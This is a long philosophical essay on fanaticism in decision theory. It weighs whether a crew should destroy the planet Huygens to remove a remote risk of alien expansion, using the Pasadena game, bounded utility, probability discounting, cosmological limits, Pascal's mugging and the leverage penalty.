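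The gamble and the money pump are strong objections to the general claim that, for any probability, some loss is large enough to justify the sacrifice. They don't refute the calculation for a particular N, M, p and q, which involves only a few possible outcomes. A decision-maker with bounded utility could set the limit high enough that she would still sacrifice Huygens to remove a one-in-a-million risk of 10¹⁷ deaths. The paradoxes would not affect her, but she would have to give up the general claim.

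### The Pasadena game

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published a stranger gamble in 2004, the Pasadena game, which mixes gains and losses. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, you win 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and lose 2ⁿ/n when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results in order gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2, or about 0.69.

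But if we take one positive term and then two negative ones, the same numbers give

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + … = ½ ln 2, or about 0.35.

A theorem by Bernhard Riemann implies that adding the terms in a different order can give any total, including plus or minus infinity. Nover and Hájek argue against relying on the order of the tosses, though it may seem the natural one to use. In their version of the game, the organisers write each payoff on a card, drop the cards and pick them up in a different order. The game is still the same, so its value should not depend on how the cards are stacked.

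An expansion could have this structure if it sometimes helped people. Suppose the expansion kills 2ⁿ/n × N people when n is odd, and saves that many who would otherwise have died when n is even. The crew can prevent it by sacrificing 7.5 billion people, half the population of Huygens. If we add the terms in the order of the tosses, the expansion causes 10.4 billion expected deaths on balance and the sacrifice is better, but if we add them in the other order, it causes 5.2 billion and the sacrifice is worse. Hyperreal values do not solve this, since they also depend on the order.

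Kenny Easwaran proposed a way to defend the first answer. If people play the Pasadena game a large fixed number of times, their average winnings are almost certain to be close to ln 2 per game. He calls this value the game's weak expectation and thinks weak expectations should guide choice. But Paul Bartha's Arroyo game, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, produces the same series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … and has no weak expectation, because its large payoffs are too likely for the average to settle near one value. It is also unclear why long-run averages should guide the crew, since an expansion of this kind would happen at most once.

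The game is hard to ignore, because if someone gives even the slightest probability to ending up in it, her whole expected value becomes undefined. Hájek and Michael Smithson observe that she could not even use expected value to choose between pizza and Chinese food for dinner.

This problem is less serious when both options carry the same risk. The Altadena game pays one dollar more than the Pasadena game on every outcome, so comparing them outcome by outcome shows that it is better. Similarly, if a Pasadena-like expansion is equally likely whatever the crew does, they can set it aside. But a sacrifice is meant to reduce the chance of the expansion from p to q. The difference between the options then includes p − q times a quantity with no definite value, so the problem remains in the choices where the crew most needs an answer.

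The Pasadena game narrows the range of threats to which the reasoning applies, but does not refute it. When every possible outcome is a loss, the order in which the terms are added does not change the expected value. The calculation fails only if the possible harms and the possible benefits each have infinite expected value. An adviser who describes the Superhappies' expansion as purely harmful avoids the problem, but she must be sure that it could not also do enormous good.

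### Repeated sacrifice

Another difficulty arises even when each choice has only two or three possible outcomes. Suppose eleven populations live one after another, each a thousand times larger than the last. Every population except the first faces an independent 1 per cent risk of destruction, which the crew can remove by destroying the planet of the population before it. Each sacrifice kills one population for certain but prevents ten times as many expected deaths in the next, so it looks right each time.

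After ten sacrifices, the chance that at least one averted a real threat is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. There is a 90.4 per cent chance that nobody would have died if the crew had never sacrificed anybody. Nine of the ten protected populations were later sacrificed themselves, so protecting them at most delayed their deaths. Only the last population survives, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it needed protecting.

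A familiar objection to utilitarianism generalises from cases like this. If we always sacrifice the present for a larger future, we never get any of those futures. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Each evening, before the man can collect his reward, God offers two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell. Each offer is good, so he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell.

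The sacrifices follow the same pattern if there are infinitely many populations. Wherever the crew plans to stop, one more sacrifice would reduce expected deaths, but if they never stop, every population dies, whereas each would have at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving if they never started. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, study endless sequences like this, in which each choice seems justified but making all of them leads to a much worse result than the earlier choices suggest. A person who could bind herself might commit to stopping after a million steps. That is harder when a different generation makes each sacrifice, because no crew can bind later ones.

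One reply is that the accessible universe is finite and will eventually run out of usable energy, so there must be a largest possible future. If it can support no more than 10⁵⁰ people at once, a population of 15 billion can have at most thirteen successors, each a thousand times larger than the one before. The sacrifices might also be far apart. A population that flourishes for a billion years before it is sacrificed has had much of its future, so it is an exaggeration to say that nobody ever gets a future.

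If there is a last population, the crew can also reason backwards from it. In the example with eleven populations, sacrificing the tenth protects the eleventh, who will go on living. Sacrificing the ninth protects only the tenth, who will die anyway. It therefore achieves nothing if the crew can still destroy the tenth planet after a threat has killed its people. Sacrificing the eighth does make sense, because the ninth will live. The policy with the fewest expected deaths is therefore to sacrifice every second population.

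| Policy | Expected deaths | Expected number of surviving populations (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Never sacrifice | about 10²⁸ × N | 10.9 |
| Sacrifice all of the first ten | about 10²⁷ × N | 1 |
| Sacrifice the 2nd, 4th, 6th, 8th and 10th | about 10²⁷ × N (0.1% fewer) | 6 |

The largest population dominates these totals, so sacrificing ten populations still causes only a tenth as many expected deaths as sacrificing none. The crew's arithmetic is correct, so anyone who thinks that nearly eleven surviving populations are better than one must object to adding up deaths in this way. The series does show that it is a mistake to judge each sacrifice separately. Before the crew counts M people as beneficiaries, they have to ask whether the same reasoning will soon require those people to die.

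Appealing to a finite universe also helps a fanatic less than it helps other people. She thinks small probabilities matter when the stakes are high enough, so even if she is nearly certain that the series must end, she cannot ignore the chance that it never does. If the series might be endless, there may be no last population to work backwards from, and every policy that leaves infinitely many populations at risk has an infinite expected death toll.

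## Ways of limiting the weight of remote possibilities

A decision-maker could try to escape these paradoxes by capping how bad any catastrophe can count as, or by ignoring catastrophes that are unlikely enough. Both limits would protect Huygens from some remote threats, but have awkward consequences. To keep the sums simple, we assume from here on that the N people are not otherwise at risk, so the expansion would kill only the M others. We also assume that the sacrifice removes the whole risk (q is zero) unless otherwise stated.

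### Bounded utility

Suppose the crew gives n deaths a disutility of

**n / (n + K)**, where K is a trillion (10¹²).

Suppose M deaths have a disutility of M/(M + K), where K is a trillion. Every extra death makes the outcome worse, but the disutility never reaches 1. A trillion deaths count for 0.5 and a hundred trillion for about 0.99. The sacrifice kills 15 billion people, which counts for 0.0148. If refraining leads to M deaths with probability p, its expected disutility is p × M/(M + K), which is always less than p. So no threat, however large, justifies the sacrifice unless p exceeds about 1.5 per cent. The crew can therefore dismiss a one-in-a-million threat to 10¹⁷ people, although it carries 100 billion expected deaths.

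The protection depends on K. If K were 10¹⁷ instead of 10¹², the threshold would fall to about one in seven million. It is hard to say what would make one value of K correct rather than another.

The ranking also changes with the scale of the choice. The crew accepts 15 certain deaths to avoid a 1 per cent chance of 10,000. But if every death toll is multiplied by a billion, the crew refuses to sacrifice 15 billion people to remove a 1 per cent chance of ten trillion deaths. Wilkinson finds this implausible because, if each life matters as much as the last, the larger choice is equivalent to a billion copies of the smaller one.

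The crew also becomes reckless when losses are very large. Ten trillion certain deaths count for 0.91, so the crew would rather take a 90 per cent chance of any number of deaths, even 10¹⁰⁰. Beckstead and Thomas think this willingness to gamble makes limits on losses even less plausible than limits on gains.

### Deaths in a distant galaxy

Suppose that 10¹⁴ people have died in a galaxy that neither the crew nor the aliens will ever reach. Those deaths already have a disutility of 0.990. Destroying Huygens adds only 0.0000015, and even an endless expansion can add no more than the remaining 0.0099. The new threshold for p is therefore 0.0000015 / 0.0099, or about 0.015 per cent, which is a hundredth of the previous threshold. In general, if D people have died elsewhere, p must exceed N / (N + K + D).

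| Unrelated deaths elsewhere (D) | No expansion justifies the sacrifice unless p exceeds |
|---|---|
| none | 1.5% |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.015% |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.5 in a million |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.15 in a million |

So whether the crew should destroy Huygens can depend on an ancient catastrophe unconnected to anyone involved. The more people died in it, the weaker the case for sparing Huygens.

The crew might reply that it should count only the deaths its own choice affects, but crews that all reason this way can produce a worse outcome by their own measure. Suppose a thousand crews each face an independent 1 per cent threat to 10¹⁷ people, which each can remove by destroying a planet like Huygens. Each crew considers only its own effects and refuses, because 1 per cent is below the threshold. At least one expansion is then almost certain to happen, which makes the total disutility almost 1. If every crew had destroyed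 its planet, 15 trillion people would have died, for a disutility of 0.94.

Bounded utility also favours some long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that somebody falsified the records of its happy past. A bounded view may prefer an act that helps a few people only if the records are false to one that helps everybody if they are true, because further benefits hardly count in a world that is already excellent. The same happens with losses. Suppose the crew is almost sure that 10¹⁷ people have died elsewhere, but thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the records are false and nobody has died. With bounded utility, it would choose an act that saves one person only if the records are false over one that saves nine only if they are true.

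Beckstead and Thomas argue that every view that avoids fanaticism and keeps "worse than" transitive depends in some strange way on distant events. The table shows an example for the crew's disutility function. The crew must accept one of two nearby risks, and in one state of the world 10¹⁵ people also die in a distant galaxy, whatever the crew does.

| Deaths | State 1 (50%) | State 2 (0.1%) | Otherwise (49.9%) |
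|---|---|---|---|
| In the distant galaxy | 10¹⁵ | 0 | 0 |
| Nearby, large risk | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0 | 0 |
| Nearby, small risk | 0 | 10¹⁵ | 0 |

If the crew ignores the distant deaths, the large risk is worse, since it threatens far more people and is 500 times as likely. But if the crew counts those deaths, the large risk has an expected disutility of 0.5000 and the small one 0.5005, so the crew chooses the large risk.

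A step in the spectrum argument compares a loss with a much larger one that is slightly less probable. For anyone who rejects such a step, we can construct a case in which the part that both options share is in a distant galaxy, and the choice nearby is between a large, likely loss and a small, unlikely one.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The crew could instead treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived it. Smith argues that people can't work with perfect precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero must also let them ignore outcomes with a probability within some margin of zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need a margin too, as would each rule after it, until people could ignore everything.

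Monton appeals to the fact that we only live once. A policy of taking long shots does well on average over enough repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to take that many. Wilkinson answers that in ethics many people make such choices, so some of the long shots will succeed. That is a good reply for charitable donations, but it is less convincing for a choice as large and rare as the one at Huygens, unless the universe contains a great many crews in the same position.

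A more basic problem is that the advice can depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million, and the crew lists 10,000 routes by which the aliens might spread, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The crew ignores them all, although their combined probability is 0.5 per cent. If the crew treats them as one possibility, it counts that 0.5 per cent and destroys Huygens whenever M exceeds three trillion. Beckstead and Thomas note that the rule fails completely when harm varies along a continuous scale, because each exact amount of harm may then have a probability of zero.

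One fix is to ignore only the least likely outcomes, up to a combined probability of one in a million. The crew could then ignore just two of the 10,000 routes. In a better version, which Beckstead and Thomas call tail discounting, the crew ranks an option's outcomes from best to worst and ignores the most extreme millionth of the probability at each end, so it no longer matters how finely they describe the outcomes.

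Yoaav Isaacs and Petra Kosonen object that ignoring very unlikely outcomes can conflict with dominance. Suppose two defences are identical except that the second also saves a thousand people in a one-in-two-million scenario. A crew that ignores the scenario is indifferent between them, though the second is never worse and might be better. Monton replies that dominance should break such ties, and tail discounters can similarly use the extreme outcomes to break them.

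Beckstead and Thomas point out that Monton's repair fails when one option almost dominates another. Suppose the second defence saves a thousand people in each of 10,000 ignored scenarios but has a two-in-a-million chance of killing one person. The crew counts the one death, ignores the lives saved, and chooses the first defence. Tail discounting avoids this, but it ranks a risk of 10⁸⁰ deaths just below the cut-off as no worse than a risk of a single death just above it.

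Kosonen also shows that people who discount small probabilities, including tail discounters, are vulnerable to money pumps. Suppose that at Huygens 10¹⁷ people are at risk, the chance of an expansion is 0.75 in a million, and a test tomorrow will either double that chance or rule the expansion out. The crew ignores the risk today, but if the test goes badly, the risk will be above the cut-off and the crew will destroy Huygens. From today's point of view, that is an even chance of killing fifteen billion people for nothing, so the crew would dismantle the weapon now, even if a hundred people died in the process. Keeping the weapon and never using it would have left the same risk of expansion and saved the hundred.

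A discounter could reply that the crew should make a plan and keep to it, and a fanatic might reply to the money pump for fanatics in the same way. A discounter could also make the cut-off vague, since it is vague which long shots are objectionable. A vague cut-off seems less arbitrary, but the crew's attitude can still change when new evidence moves the probability across it.

Even discounting small probabilities may do little to help Huygens. Wilkinson says he prefers a reading of Smith's proposal on which the cut-off for an option with finitely many outcomes is always below the probability of the least likely one, so no outcome is ignored. This reading deals with the St Petersburg gamble, but in the ordinary sacrifice case it gives the same verdict as expected value.

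### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Tarsney argues that stochastic dominance alone often requires us to choose the option with the higher expected value, because we know so little about how good or bad the rest of the universe is. Suppose p is one in a million and M is 10¹⁷. Suppose also that the value of everything the crew cannot affect, measured in lives, follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which extreme values are much more likely than on a normal curve. Assume that its spread is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ lives, meaning that half the probability lies within that distance of the middle, and that this value is independent of whether the threat expands.

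Take any level of badness and ask how likely each option is to push the total past it.

- The sacrifice does so only if the rest of the universe falls short of that level by less than fifteen billion lives. For a level in the middle of the curve, the chance is about 0.32 in a million.
- Refraining does so if the threat expands and the rest of the universe falls short by less than 10¹⁷ lives. For the same level, the chance is about 0.45 in a million.

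The sacrifice also has the smaller chance at every other level, so it stochastically dominates refraining. The crew must then prefer the sacrifice whatever their attitude to risk, and they don't need to multiply deaths by probabilities to reach that conclusion. If the spread were ten times smaller, the figures for the middle of the curve would be about 3.2 and 0.5 in a million, and neither option would dominate.

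Tarsney proves that, with enough uncertainty of the right shape, an option with a higher expected value always becomes dominant. But he also proves that, for any fixed amount of uncertainty, dominance doesn't rank the options when one's advantage depends on a small enough difference in probability, however large the stakes. For an option to be dominant in a case like this one, p − q must be greater than roughly N divided by the spread of the uncertainty. Once M is large enough, increasing it further doesn't help the option meet this condition.

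This limit matters more at Huygens than in the cases Tarsney focuses on. Suppose a donor could either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of averting an enormous disaster. For dominance to require the long shot, the donor's uncertainty needs a spread of only about a million lives, and Tarsney estimates that our uncertainty about past lives on Earth alone amounts to at least billions. The crew would need a spread of about 15 quadrillion. Dominance can therefore require the donor to take the long shot without requiring the crew to destroy a planet, unless the crew is extremely uncertain about life elsewhere. The argument also assumes that value adds up impartially across all lives, wherever they are.

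### Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to object to views that reject fanaticism. The objection takes its name from an old complaint about judging populations by their average welfare. Judging that way makes the value of having a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, so prospective parents ought to study Egyptology. Bounded utility has the same fault, as the distant deaths showed. Tail discounting does not, because adding the same known amount to every outcome doesn't change how it ranks the options, but Wilkinson shows that its ranking still depends on what we don't know.

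Suppose the risk of expansion is one in two million, which a tail discounter with a cut-off of one in a million ignores. A crew that knew how many people have lived and suffered in some unexplored galaxy would spare Huygens, whatever the number. But if the crew is uncertain enough about that number, destroying Huygens stochastically dominates sparing it, so the crew must destroy it.

Wilkinson's own example involves uncertainty about the Indus Valley Civilisation, about which scholars know even less than about ancient Egypt. You must prefer the risky option until you do years of research, even though you would then prefer the safe one whatever you discovered. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

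Russell objects that the principles behind these arguments contradict one another. Beckstead and Thomas's argument seems to rest on separability, the principle that adding the same unaffected events to two options never changes their ranking. Russell shows that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, using an earlier result about unbounded utilities that Goodsell applied to populations.

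In a simple version, Threat Heads occurs only if a coin lands heads, and then kills 2 people with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Threat Tails is the same, but occurs only if the coin lands tails. The two threats are equally bad. Suppose a distant galaxy suffers exactly as many deaths as Threat Heads would cause. The total deaths are as follows.

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
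|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat Heads nearby | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Threat Tails nearby | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

Threat Tails is now worse by stochastic dominance, so a distant event has changed the ranking of two threats that were equally bad. If only the number of deaths matters, everyone who accepts stochastic dominance faces this result, whether or not they are fanatics. Russell concludes that we should not trust our intuitions about separability. Restricting the principle to options with finitely many outcomes removes the contradiction and still supports fanaticism, but Russell's question of what could justify only the restricted version remains unanswered.

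He also describes keeping full separability by giving each galaxy its own limit on how much its gains and losses can count. In a universe of two galaxies, deaths in one would then never affect how the crew weighs deaths in the other. But if the number of galaxies is unlimited, so is the total badness, and preventing an expansion that would ruin enough of them could justify the sacrifice, however unlikely the expansion was.

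The Indus Valley argument relies on a different principle. If one option would not be better than another no matter what you learned, then it is not better now. Russell points out that fanatics break this rule themselves. They can prefer one of two independent St Petersburg threats, then reverse that preference after learning how the other one turned out, whatever the result. The rule therefore cannot consistently be used to support fanaticism.

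In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that full separability is false and proposes a weaker principle that applies only when the distant events are statistically independent of the options. The deaths in the distant galaxy above depended on the same coin as the threats nearby, so the principle doesn't apply to them and the contradiction disappears. It does apply to the uncertainty about an unexplored galaxy, which is independent of the crew's options, so the argument for fanaticism survives. Wilkinson prefers this principle to Russell's restriction, which would allow our choices to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game.

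He accepts the weaker principle because each possible discovery about the distant past leaves the same pair of options, with the same amount added to every outcome. If the first option is better in each of these pairs, it should be better overall. The St Petersburg threats don't have this structure, because learning the result of one replaces a gamble with a known loss.

This seems a good answer to the charge of inconsistency, though Wilkinson says only that, as far as he can tell, the new principle is consistent with fanaticism. But he acknowledges that, together with stochastic dominance, the principle implies almost all of expected value theory. Anyone who thinks that a cautious person may reasonably prefer saving nine people for certain to an even chance of saving twenty must therefore reject it. The objection to bounded utility that relies on a known number of distant deaths needs a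 much weaker principle, one that Russell's contradictions don't affect.

### Small differences in probability

So far, this section has applied the limits to choices between a certain loss and a remote one. Tarsney thinks such choices are unusual. A voter slightly changes a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, and someone working to prevent human extinction slightly changes a risk that will remain either way. Anyone who objects to destroying Huygens to reduce a risk from one in two million to zero will probably also object if doing so would reduce it from just over 50 per cent to 50 per cent.

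Neither bounded utility nor tail discounting reliably supports that objection. Tail discounting counts the second reduction just as expected value does, because neither probability is small. Bounded utility can justify the sacrifice when the expansion is already very likely, because the crew then expects a near-maximal disaster and fifteen billion more deaths would hardly count. If the sacrifice lowers the probability of expansion from p to q, it is justified when p − q exceeds about 1.5 per cent of (1 − q). When q is 99.999 per cent, a reduction of one in two million is enough.

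Tarsney describes a rule he calls quantile discounting, which does support the objection. It orders each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the options at every percentile. An option wins if it is better at all but a tiny range of percentiles, however much worse it is in that range.

The table shows what each view recommends when M is 10¹⁷, K is a trillion, and both kinds of discounting ignore probabilities below one in a million.

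| The sacrifice lowers the risk | Expected value | Bounded utility | Tail discounting | Quantile discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 in 2 million to zero | sacrifice | refrain | refrain | refrain |
| by 1 in 2 million, to 50% | sacrifice | refrain | sacrifice | refrain |
| by 1 in 2 million, to 99.999% | sacrifice | sacrifice | sacrifice | refrain |
| from 2% to zero | sacrifice | sacrifice | sacrifice | no verdict |

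These verdicts assume that the crew knows what the rest of the universe is like. If the crew were uncertain about this in the way Tarsney describes, with a spread of 3 × 10¹⁶ lives, the sacrifice would stochastically dominate in every row and all four views would recommend it.

Quantile discounting protects Huygens most consistently, but Tarsney proves that any rule this protective leads to cyclic preferences. Suppose the crew refuses to sacrifice a planet to reduce the risk of a disaster by one in four or less, however large the disaster. There are four equally likely states of the world, and the crew makes four refusals. Each refusal saves one planet in every state but destroys four more planets in one of them.

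| Planets lost | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After refusal 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After refusal 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| After refusal 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| After refusal 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The crew considers each row better than the one before, but the last row is the same as the first. A more realistic cut-off of one in a million produces the same kind of cycle, with a million states and a million refusals.

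The proof assumes only that things could always be worse, that getting a worse outcome for certain is worse than getting a better one for certain, and that preferences should not run in a circle. A defender could deny the first assumption by choosing a utility function that reaches its worst possible value, but she would then have to be indifferent to any deaths beyond that point. Or she could accept cyclic preferences, since nobody is likely to exploit a crew through a million separate choices. Tarsney grants that this softens the problem, but thinks cyclic preferences are still too serious a defect to accept.

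### Permissivism

Tarsney therefore rejects both extremes. He thinks the money pump shows that a rational person cannot be a fanatic, and the cycles show that she cannot always ignore small differences in probability. He thinks rationality permits a range of attitudes between these extremes, a view he calls constrained permissivism.

A person may maximise any bounded utility function that always ranks better outcomes higher. She can set the bounds so wide that she makes the same choice as someone who maximises expected value, for every threat she will ever face, or so narrow that remote threats hardly affect her choices. She may also have no settled preference between some options.

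Gaps of that kind seem to lead to mistakes. Suppose the crew has no preference between refraining and attacking Huygens, with or without a warning. A warning would let some people escape without making the attack any less effective. The crew could reject the attack with a warning, because it doesn't prefer that to refraining, and later attack without one, because it doesn't prefer refraining to that. It would then have killed more people than it needed to.

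Tarsney answers that a preference is a kind of intention, and that a rational person's intentions must not add up to a plan that another available plan dominates. Once the crew rejects attacking with a warning, it must intend not to attack without one, because its earlier choice has filled the gap in its preferences. The same requirement stops a near-fanatic from always exchanging a known loss for a worse gamble, as happened in the money pump. She can match expected value on any finite list of choices, but she must limit how far she follows it. Nobody who avoids cyclic preferences can match all four refusals in the table.

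The view depends on allowing a rational person to have no definite ranking of some pairs of options. If she must rank every pair, Tarsney's argument against fanaticism implies that she must refuse some long shots however much is at stake. He finds the requirement to rank every pair less convincing than the rest of the argument.

Under permissivism, the president and her adviser could agree that the risk was one in a million and that 10¹⁷ people were threatened, yet one could favour the sacrifice and the other oppose it without either being irrational. Tarsney hopes that uncertainty about the value of the rest of the universe will narrow such disagreements in practice, but that uncertainty would have to be something like 15 quadrillion lives to settle this one.

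## What probability the feared expansion deserves

Many of the examples so far assume that an expansion could harm infinitely many people. Whether that is possible depends partly on physics.

### How far an expansion could spread

The space between distant galaxies is expanding. In the standard cosmological model, this expansion is speeding up, and the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double about every 12 billion years. A ray of light will then pass about half as many groups in each such period as in the one before. Because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … has a finite total, the light will never reach some galaxies.

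In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that light leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. This region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those we can observe, and about three of them become unreachable each year. A fleet averaging a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as light could.

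Even if the universe contains infinitely many people, an expansion that starts in one place can harm only finitely many of them. Infinitely many separate expansions might start in regions too far apart to interact, but the crew at Huygens could affect almost none of them.

The finite limit is still very high. Ord estimates that the region contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. If the N people are not otherwise at risk, as in the last section, the sacrifice lowers expected deaths when (p − q)M > N. With 10²³ stars and a population the size of Huygens's around each, lowering the risk by more than one in 10²³ would be enough. Physics may rule out an infinite M, but it does little to weaken the argument from large finite numbers.

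The limit also depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. Physicists describe it with a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. In the standard model, w is −1. Ord explains that the reachable region stays finite if w is between −1 and −1/3. If w were between −1/3 and zero, the expansion would slow, and light could eventually pass any number of galaxies.

Recent measurements leave open the possibility that the universe's accelerating expansion will end. Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?*, note that data from a large galaxy survey, combined with observations of supernovae, favour changing dark energy over a constant at 2.6 to 3.9 sigma, below the five sigma physicists usually want before they announce a discovery. One collection of supernovae weakly supports their proposed model, in which the acceleration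 eventually ends, while the other two are inconclusive. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, fits a different model and finds a 93.8 per cent probability, given his data and assumptions, that the universe will eventually collapse, which would leave any threat only a finite time to spread.

Ord doubts that a civilisation could control infinite resources, even if there were no limit on how far it could travel. Most matter may have decayed before the civilisation reached it, and the civilisation would meet others expanding on every side. But he allows that a civilisation in such a universe might just be able to perform an infinite amount of computation with a finite supply of energy, and perhaps last forever.

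### Other routes to an infinite effect

Tarsney and Wilkinson consider it much less certain that our actions can affect infinitely many lives than that infinitely many lives exist. They nevertheless describe several ways it could happen:

- **New universes:** on the physicist Lee Smolin's hypothesis of cosmological natural selection, events in one universe affect others. Our descendants might learn to create new universes deliberately.
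- **Infinite computation:** a future computer might perform infinitely many operations in a finite time, and so simulate infinitely many minds.
- **Random fluctuations:** on some versions of the standard model, chance fluctuations go on producing brains, and even whole galaxies, forever after the stars have burned out.

The fluctuations make no difference to the crew's choice because, as with the random effects of Rita's paper, the crew has no reason to think that an attack makes any particular brain more likely.

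New universes and infinite computation are harder to set aside, because an expansion could make them predictably more likely. Suppose the crew thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that anyone could ever create universes without end, and a one-in-a-million chance that the Superhappies would then fill them with altered people. An attack that prevented this would remove a one-in-10¹⁸ chance of an infinite loss, which still outweighs fifteen billion deaths. Unless the crew ignores small probabilities, it can avoid this conclusion only by ruling out such technology completely, and nobody knows enough physics to do that.

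Humanity might also use such technology, for good or ill, so the crew would have to ask who is more likely to use it well.

Tarsney and Wilkinson mention another possible argument for the sacrifice, based on evidential decision theory, which counts a choice as evidence about what similar people choose. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many crews in almost the same position. Under this theory, attacking Huygens makes it more likely that the other crews attack too. But the populations of infinitely many planets like Huygens would then die as well, so the argument does not clearly favour the sacrifice.

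### Pascal's mugging

A finite threat can be just as overwhelming if it is large enough. In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars. He says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

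Yudkowsky was worried about Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that bases a hypothesis's probability on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra binary digit in the program halves the probability. Adding an arrow takes only a few digits, so it lowers the probability by a modest factor while raising the death toll by a vastly larger one. Yudkowsky would not pay the mugger, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

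*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes an offer instead of a threat. A mugger without a gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal thinks the chance of this might be one in a thousand. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the value, Pascal lowers his estimate because he doubts that the man has so much money. The mugger then claims magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and will keep any promise he makes, at one in ten quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is about 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

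Pascal reasoned better at first, when he let the probability fall as the promised prize grew. He later agreed to a single probability for every promise, which let the mugger name whatever prize he needed. The adviser at Huygens would make the same mistake if she fixed p and then imagined larger and larger values of M.

Whether a larger threat means more expected deaths depends on how fast its probability, p, falls as the number of people threatened, M, grows. If p is proportional to 1/√M, a threat a hundred times larger still means ten times as many expected deaths. If p is proportional to 1/M, the expected deaths stay the same. People who lie about threats can name any number they like, which is a reason to trust large numbers less, but it does not show that p falls as fast as 1/M.

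### The leverage penalty

Yudkowsky considered treating hypotheses as less probable if they require a lot of computation. Under that rule, we should suspect that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since a backdrop would take less computation than real galaxies. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* cites an alternative that the economist Robin Hanson suggested in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Hanson proposed doubting that one particular person has power over a huge population, rather than doubting that the population exists.

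This idea became known as the leverage penalty. Suppose M people exist and one of them can decide whether the rest live. If all you know is that you are one of the M, the chance that you are that person is 1/M. So before you learn more, the expected number of people you can save is about one, however large M is.

Evidence can then raise the probability p. Suppose the crew's observations are L times as likely if the fate of M people really depends on the crew as if it does not. As long as p is small, it is roughly L/M, so refraining from the attack leads to about L expected deaths. An attack that is certain to work therefore lowers expected deaths only when L > N.

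The evidence must therefore be more than fifteen billion times more likely if the threat is real than if it is not, whether the aliens threaten 10¹⁷ people or 10³³. Six independent observations would be enough if each were a hundred times more likely when the threat is real. Meeting the aliens and hearing their plans might provide evidence that strong, but a stranger's word would not. The threshold is rough, because if a thousand crews had the same power, the starting probability would be a thousand times higher and the evidence could be a thousand times weaker.

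The penalty also gives a reason for the infinitely small probabilities that seemed hard to justify earlier. If the expansion would take one life at each position in an endless row, the crew's starting probability is 1/ω, where ω is the infinite number of positions. Evidence of strength L raises this to L/ω, and the crew should again attack only if L is greater than N.

Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) objects that no evidence could overcome a penalty this large. In his example, the mugger answers a sceptic with an astonishing display in the sky. If the sceptic started with a probability of 1 in 3↑↑↑3, even evidence that multiplies it by a googol leaves it practically unchanged. Yet almost anyone who saw the display would begin to take the mugger seriously. A strict penalty would also force us to dismiss any number of experiments as flukes if they supported a theory on which our descendants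 could create 3↑↑↑3 lives, because the theory gives people alive now so much influence.

This objection is strong when M is infinite or absurdly large. It is much weaker for the numbers that ordinary physics allows, because nine observations that each favor the threat by a hundred to one can overcome a starting probability of one in 10¹⁷. The penalty therefore seems a reasonable guide for threats that must spread through the reachable universe, but a poor one for threats that depend on new physics.

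### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the difficulty arises even without a mugger. In his model, someone enters a number into an unknown environment and gets back another number, which has some utility for her. She has already seen a few results and gives a positive probability to every computable rule that fits them. A computer can calculate a minimum for each probability from the rule's program alone.

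De Blanc's proof concerns an input she has not yet tried:

1. List all possible programs in order. For each place in the list, find the largest result that any program up to that point gives for the new input. These records grow so fast that they exceed any function a computer can calculate, and do so infinitely often.
2. A computer can calculate the minimum probabilities, so the probabilities cannot always shrink fast enough to make up for the growing records.
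3. If utility has no limit, and grows at least as fast as some unbounded function that a computer can calculate, then infinitely many hypotheses have a probability and a utility whose product is at least 1 in size.
4. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size never settles on a total.

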